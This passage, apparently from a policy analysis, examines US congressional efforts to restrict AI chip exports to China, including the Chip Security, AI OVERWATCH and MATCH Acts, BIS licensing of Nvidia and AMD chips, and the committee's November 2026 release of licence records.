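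Supporters present the arms sales model as a strength. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, said the review follows the same process used for arms sales since 1976. Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a resolution of disapproval. It came close in 2019, when both chambers voted against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him.

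The review would still have some effect, because Congress would learn of each sale in advance, including the buyer's name and the government's reasoning, and members could embarrass an administration or bargain with it. Some sales might never reach the committees because officials would not want to defend them. But to block a sale the president is determined to allow, Congress would need about as much support as it needs to override any other veto, and it would have less time.

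### The White House case against the bill

David Sacks objected that strict controls give China's market to Huawei. A ban on Blackwell sales would guarantee Huawei customers for as long as it lasted, and a review of every other licence would make American chips unreliable for anyone planning a data centre. His second objection concerned the president's authority. A president can offer or withhold chips in talks with Beijing, and a ban without a waiver removes that choice.

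The sponsors answered Sacks's complaint about authority by comparing chip exports to arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee presented the review as oversight of technology with military uses, and the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce. The comparison fits the review, which would leave the president in control of nearly every sale, but it does not cover the ban. Congress does not normally forbid all sales of a class of weapon to a country for a fixed period without allowing the president to make exceptions, so Sacks's complaint has more force there. The ban may still be good policy, but the sponsors need to defend it on its merits.

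The commercial argument depends largely on whether American sales replace Chinese chips or add to them. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an H200 sold to China adds to the country's total computing power and takes little business from Huawei. That was probably the case in early 2026, because Chinese manufacturers could produce so few advanced chips. Sacks could reply that the sales still keep Chinese developers used to Nvidia's software, which would matter more once Huawei's output grows. The bill as introduced would have required the Director of National Intelligence to determine whether the Chinese Communist Party would reduce its efforts to make its own chips if Chinese companies could buy American ones.

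### The defence bill negotiations

A year earlier, senators had tried to use the defence bill to pass chip controls through the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority. Negotiators dropped the act from the fiscal 2026 bill in December 2025. Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the measure, later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

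Banks then took up the AI OVERWATCH Act. AIP's *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026* (2026) lists two Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors for the Senate version, which was introduced on 30 April 2026. In July, Banks got it into the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The Senate text also included the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act.

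The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act concerns the machines that make chips. Michael Baumgartner offered the House text as an *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). By Faisal's account, it would restrict equipment sales to China by ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. An earlier version would have banned the companies from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened this to a requirement for US permission. The change matters to ASML, which expected China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026.

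The MATCH Act is also relevant to the argument about Huawei. Refusing to sell chips to China has more effect if Chinese manufacturers cannot replace them, and those manufacturers need foreign equipment to expand. The act would therefore make the other two bills more effective, but it depends on cooperation from governments whose companies would lose equipment sales.

The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July, but it is unclear whether that bill included any of the three measures. Huizenga had submitted the Chip Security Act as an amendment in June, but the Rules Committee keeps many submitted amendments off the floor. Negotiators could still take the measures from the Senate bill if the House bill lacks them. In mid-October the Senate bill was still the Armed Services Committee's version, which the full Senate had not passed, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and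 Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). So the House committee's bills may reach the president through a text that a Senate committee wrote.

Opponents wanted the measures left out of the defence bill. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, urged Congress to pass a version that would not harm the AI chip industry. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking chairman, had been the remaining obstacle among lawmakers. Politico, as quoted by Political Wire, called Scott's support on 3 December "a significant endorsement". Faisal, drawing on Bloomberg, went further, reporting that Scott had signed off on attaching all three measures to the bill.

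Scott gave this approval shortly before opening the hearing with Huang. In the opening statement, printed in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Scott said members of both parties had spent months raising concerns about smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access. If advanced chips were going to China, Scott said, "that door must be slammed shut". The scandal over Nvidia's customers probably made it harder for Scott to keep withholding approval, though Scott may already have been moving toward it. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, backed all three measures. Banks asked Huang why Nvidia was now "for" legislation it had paid to defeat, which suggests the company had given up open opposition.

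As of 4 December 2026, negotiators had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. Bloomberg expected its release within days.

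## What became law and who changed export policy

None of the four main AI bills had become law by 4 December 2026, but one of the committee's less prominent bills had. On 19 August 2025 President Trump signed H.R. 1316, the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It requires BIS to report to Congress every year on how it has handled certain licence applications, but does not restrict any exports.

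### The 2025 transparency law

The law amends ECRA to require BIS to send an annual report to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees. The first was due by 19 August 2026. For each application, BIS must name the applicant and the buyer, and give the buyer's location, a description of the item, its estimated value, the date and the decision. It must also list its end-use checks, which test whether buyers comply with the controls, and their results. Only the aggregate statistics can become public, and BIS must leave out anything that might jeopardise an investigation.

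The report covers fewer buyers than the law's title suggests. A buyer must be in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and be on the BIS Entity List or Military End-User List. Being on the Defense Department's separate list of alleged Chinese military companies is not enough. A licence to sell H200s to Tencent would therefore appear in the report only if Tencent were also on a BIS list.

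The bill met almost no resistance. The House passed it by voice vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Signs Amendment to Export Control Reform Act* (2025). On 22 July 2025, the Senate took it out of the Banking Committee and passed it by unanimous consent, according to the action log in Plural Policy's *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act*. It helped that the bill left every licensing decision with BIS. A more demanding bill from December 2023 would have required updates on licensing every 90 days, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *House Foreign Affairs Marks Up Export Control Bills*.

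### Counting the committee's bills

At least one other export control bill from the committee appears to have become law. H.R. 6603, the No Technology for Terror Act, tightened restrictions on sending American goods and technology to Iran. The committee approved it under McCaul, and Congress included its text in the April 2024 law that funded aid to Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan.

The defence bill for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on AI, advanced chips and several other technologies. McCaul and Gregory Meeks had sponsored a bill on the subject in 2023. The law's restrictions apply to investment, and the Treasury administers them, so they are not export controls in the sense used here.

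The count below covers bills introduced from 2023 to 2025 that deal mainly with BIS's dual-use controls and that won a vote in the committee or the House. A bill reintroduced in a new Congress counts twice. The count leaves out bills on weapons exports, sanctions and investment, including those on submarines and defence trade with Australia and Britain that the committee lists in *Countering China in the 118th Congress* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024).

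| Furthest point reached by 4 December 2026 | Bills | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Became law | 2 | H.R. 1316 (licensing reports); H.R. 6603 (Iran), inside another law |
| Passed the House only | 5 | H.R. 8152 and H.R. 2683 (remote access); H.R. 6602 (disputes between departments); H.R. 6606 (ECRA's statement of policy); H.R. 2503 (undersea cables) |
| Approved by the committee, no known floor vote | 11 | H.R. 8315 (ENFORCE Act); H.R. 3447 (Chip Security Act); H.R. 6875 (AI OVERWATCH Act); H.R. 1809 and H.R. 2505 (technology in Iranian drones); H.R. 4505 (export control officers); H.R. 4920 (BIS computer systems); H.R. 5853 (civil penalties); H.R. 6322 (whistleblowers); H.R. 6331 (definitions in ECRA); H.R. 6624 (synthetic biology) |

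The figures are minimums, since minor bills are easy to miss. A sixth bill, H.R. 7151 on export control enforcement, probably belongs in the second row. Punchbowl News' *China Week Suspensions* shows that House leaders scheduled it under suspension of the rules in 2024, and nearly every bill they bring up that way passes. The last row includes both the ENFORCE Act, which has lapsed, and the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, which were close to becoming law through the defence bill.

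### The April 2026 markup

On 22 April 2026 the committee took up 22 measures and approved them all, including six of the eleven bills in the last row. About 17 of the 22 concerned export controls or the running of BIS. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) contrasted this activity with the administration, which had so far held back from significant new restrictions.

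The committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records mostly lopsided votes. Members voted 44–0 to give the government ten years to bring cases over export violations, 43–1 to reward whistleblowers, and 43–0 for a bill against foreign companies that extract the key features of closed American AI models. The committee passed the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment, 36–8. If allied governments did not match US restrictions within the bill's 150-day deadline, BIS would have to extend US jurisdiction to all their chipmaking tools built with American technology (FDD Action, 2026).

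The closest vote was 25–19, on H.R. 8036, which would let the secretaries of State, Defense and Energy submit proposed rules to the cabinet-level board that ranks above BIS in licensing disputes. This would weaken the Commerce Department's control over rule-writing. Some of the other measures were more favorable to exporters. One would promote exports of American AI systems (37–7), and another, by Meeks, would speed up licensing (44–0). The committee also voted 43–0 for a study of how well the chip controls on China work.

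The House had already passed a bill with the same official title as H.R. 7962, which concerns disputes between departments over licences. That earlier bill, H.R. 6602, reached the Senate Banking Committee in March 2024, according to LegiList's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, and lapsed there.

It is unclear how many of the 22 measures later reached the House floor. In June 2026, the tracker in LegiList's *Trade Restrictions* still listed no action after the committee vote for at least four of them, and AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* showed no later action on the MATCH Act.

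### Who set chip policy

While these bills moved through Congress, the executive branch repeatedly changed which chips China could buy. Four of its decisions set the pattern:

- **7 October 2022:** BIS began requiring licences to send China AI chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. It also restricted exports of chipmaking equipment.
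- **17 October 2023:** BIS dropped the data-exchange threshold, which Nvidia had got around by slowing the connections on chips made for China. It also extended the licence requirement to many more countries.
- **April 2025:** The government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, which stayed just under the 2023 limits.
- **July 2025:** The administration said it would grant H20 licences after all. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue.

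The committee influenced the 2022 rule only indirectly. McCaul and other Republicans had complained for years that BIS approved too many sales to China, but Democrats controlled the House in 2022, and no bill on AI chips was close to passing. However, Ed Royce, the committee's chairman in 2018, had sponsored the bill that became ECRA, the statute BIS relied on for the rule. ECRA may be the committee's largest effect on chip policy to date, although it let the executive decide whether to act.

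In 2023 members of the committee pressed for tighter controls. BIS also had its own reason to tighten them, because Nvidia was openly selling chips that defeated the purpose of the first rule. *Markup of Various Measures* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023) records that members took up two bills on BIS procedure, H.R. 6602 and H.R. 6606, on 13 December, about two months after BIS issued its new rule. Neither bill would have changed a chip threshold.

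The H20 decisions are harder to credit to the committee. Most of the visible pressure to restrict the chip came from the leaders of the House select committee on China, who asked the White House in January 2025 to consider a restriction. The select committee is a separate body that cannot report bills. Many members of both committees opposed the July reversal but could only object afterwards. The Foreign Affairs Committee had the same chairman and largely the same views between April and July, so its pressure cannot explain why policy tightened and then loosened. Trade talks with Beijing are a better explanation, since officials linked the reopening to Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets.

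The White House made the H200 decision in December 2025 in much the same way, and used existing powers to carry it out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, the administration combined a licence rule under ECRA with a 25 per cent import tariff under a different trade law. The chips would enter the United States from Taiwan for a security review, and the government would collect its share when they arrived.

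### Publishing the licence records

The committee can also influence policy through oversight, which does not require Senate approval or the president's signature. ECRA keeps licence applications confidential, partly to protect companies' commercial information. The chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can ask to see them, but the committee can publish them only if its members decide that secrecy is contrary to the national interest.

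The committee used this power on 19 November 2026 to release AI chip license records. *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026) presents the release as Mast's decision, but Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that members voted on it. The records probably did not come from the new annual report, because BIS's tables are dated 11 May 2026, three months before the first report was due.

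BIS approved the sale of 879,868 AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell. The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists many of them. Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD could sell the same number to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. BIS also approved 43,000 chips for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. According to the committee, every application listed the risk of diversion as "low", even though some of Nvidia's applications named two intermediaries that Mast called suspected smuggling fronts.

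The tables mark these sales "Approved, not shipped" because an approval is only permission to ship. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee in July 2026 that shipments had begun but were "very few". Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, said that sales were limited because the Chinese government had not authorised imports.

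Critics sometimes treated approvals as deliveries. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that over 30 per cent of the chips "sent to China" had gone to companies on the Defense Department's list. That figure matches the approvals, where Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD account for 272,000 of the 879,868 chips, or 31 per cent, but it does not show who received chips. The Defense Department also added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licences. McGuire's broader question, whether Commerce had reviewed the applications seriously, does not depend on deliveries.

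BIS answered that Congress had also received information on denials, and that several agencies take part in each decision. The Commerce Department pointed to the extra security requirements in its January 2026 rule. Nvidia said that the review had taken more than half a year and that the company had since stopped shipping H200s to China. AMD said it complied with the law. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, thought that approving about one chip in four showed some restraint. The ratio may reflect restraint, but it is weak evidence of it, because companies may request more than they expect to get and some applications may still have been pending in May.

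There was no clear change in policy in the two weeks after the disclosure. BIS had released its remote access rule on 16 November, three days before the disclosure, so the rule cannot have been a response to it. As of 4 December, there was no sign that BIS had revoked the H200 licences or rewritten the January rule. Revoking the licences would have had little immediate effect because Nvidia was no longer shipping.

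Nvidia changed more than BIS did. On 30 November, the day before Jensen Huang's interview with House members, the company announced its tracking software requirement and said it would hire a chief compliance officer, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Three Issues at the Heart of Congress's Jensen Huang Hearings* (2026). The timing suggests the hearings mattered. But the scandal over Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy had started before the committee published anything, and it probably put more pressure on Nvidia than the licence tables did.

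### Whether the committee's pressure affects BIS

The January 2026 rule is the best evidence that the threat of legislation can shape export policy even if the bill never passes. Both the GAIN AI Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act had sought to protect the supply of chips to American customers, and BIS then included a condition with the same aim in its rule. BIS may have reached this condition independently. Still, an agency can easily borrow a condition from Congress, and doing so makes an unpopular decision easier to defend and weakens the case for a binding law.

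Oversight could have a similar effect. Officials who expect the committee to read, and perhaps publish, their licensing decisions have a reason to document them and refuse the worst applications. This influence is hard to observe because the applications it deters are never filed and so don't appear in the records.

The licence records are evidence against the view that pending bills strongly constrained BIS. BIS had known since 2018 that the committee could obtain and publish such records, yet it still approved sales through intermediaries that looked suspicious to Mast. The committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act almost unanimously midway through the period when BIS was approving these sales. If pending bills were a strong constraint, BIS would probably have been more cautious in those months.

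Testimony in December suggested that Nvidia's customers had closer access to BIS than legislators normally have. The committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026) says that Kessler sent Teter draft security conditions for H200 sales in early 2026. Teter passed them to Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, collected their edits and, at Kessler's request, presented their position on a call with several US agencies. The committee says that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions, which goes further than the testimony it reports. The companies commented on a draft, and the committee does not say which of their edits BIS accepted.

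Meeks, the senior Democrat, gave a separate account of Huang's interview in *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026). He said the White House had advised Huang to be "thoughtful" in answering the committee, and asked why the administration had not vetted H200 applications carefully. Both accounts come from politicians with an interest in the result, and the interviews took place behind closed doors.

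On this evidence, the committee has had some effect on the conditions attached to sales and on how much the public knows about them, but much less on whether China may buy a given chip. The president made that decision for the H200, and the H20 reversals show how quickly an administration can change export policy without Congress.

The committee's pressure on BIS may increase in 2027. Control of Congress changes hands in January, according to Mollenkamp's *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (2026). Meeks has said that Nvidia's sales to China will draw more questions next year (EconoTimes, *Meeks Says Nvidia's Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027*, 2026). A Democratic majority on the committee could vote to publish more licence records without Republican support.
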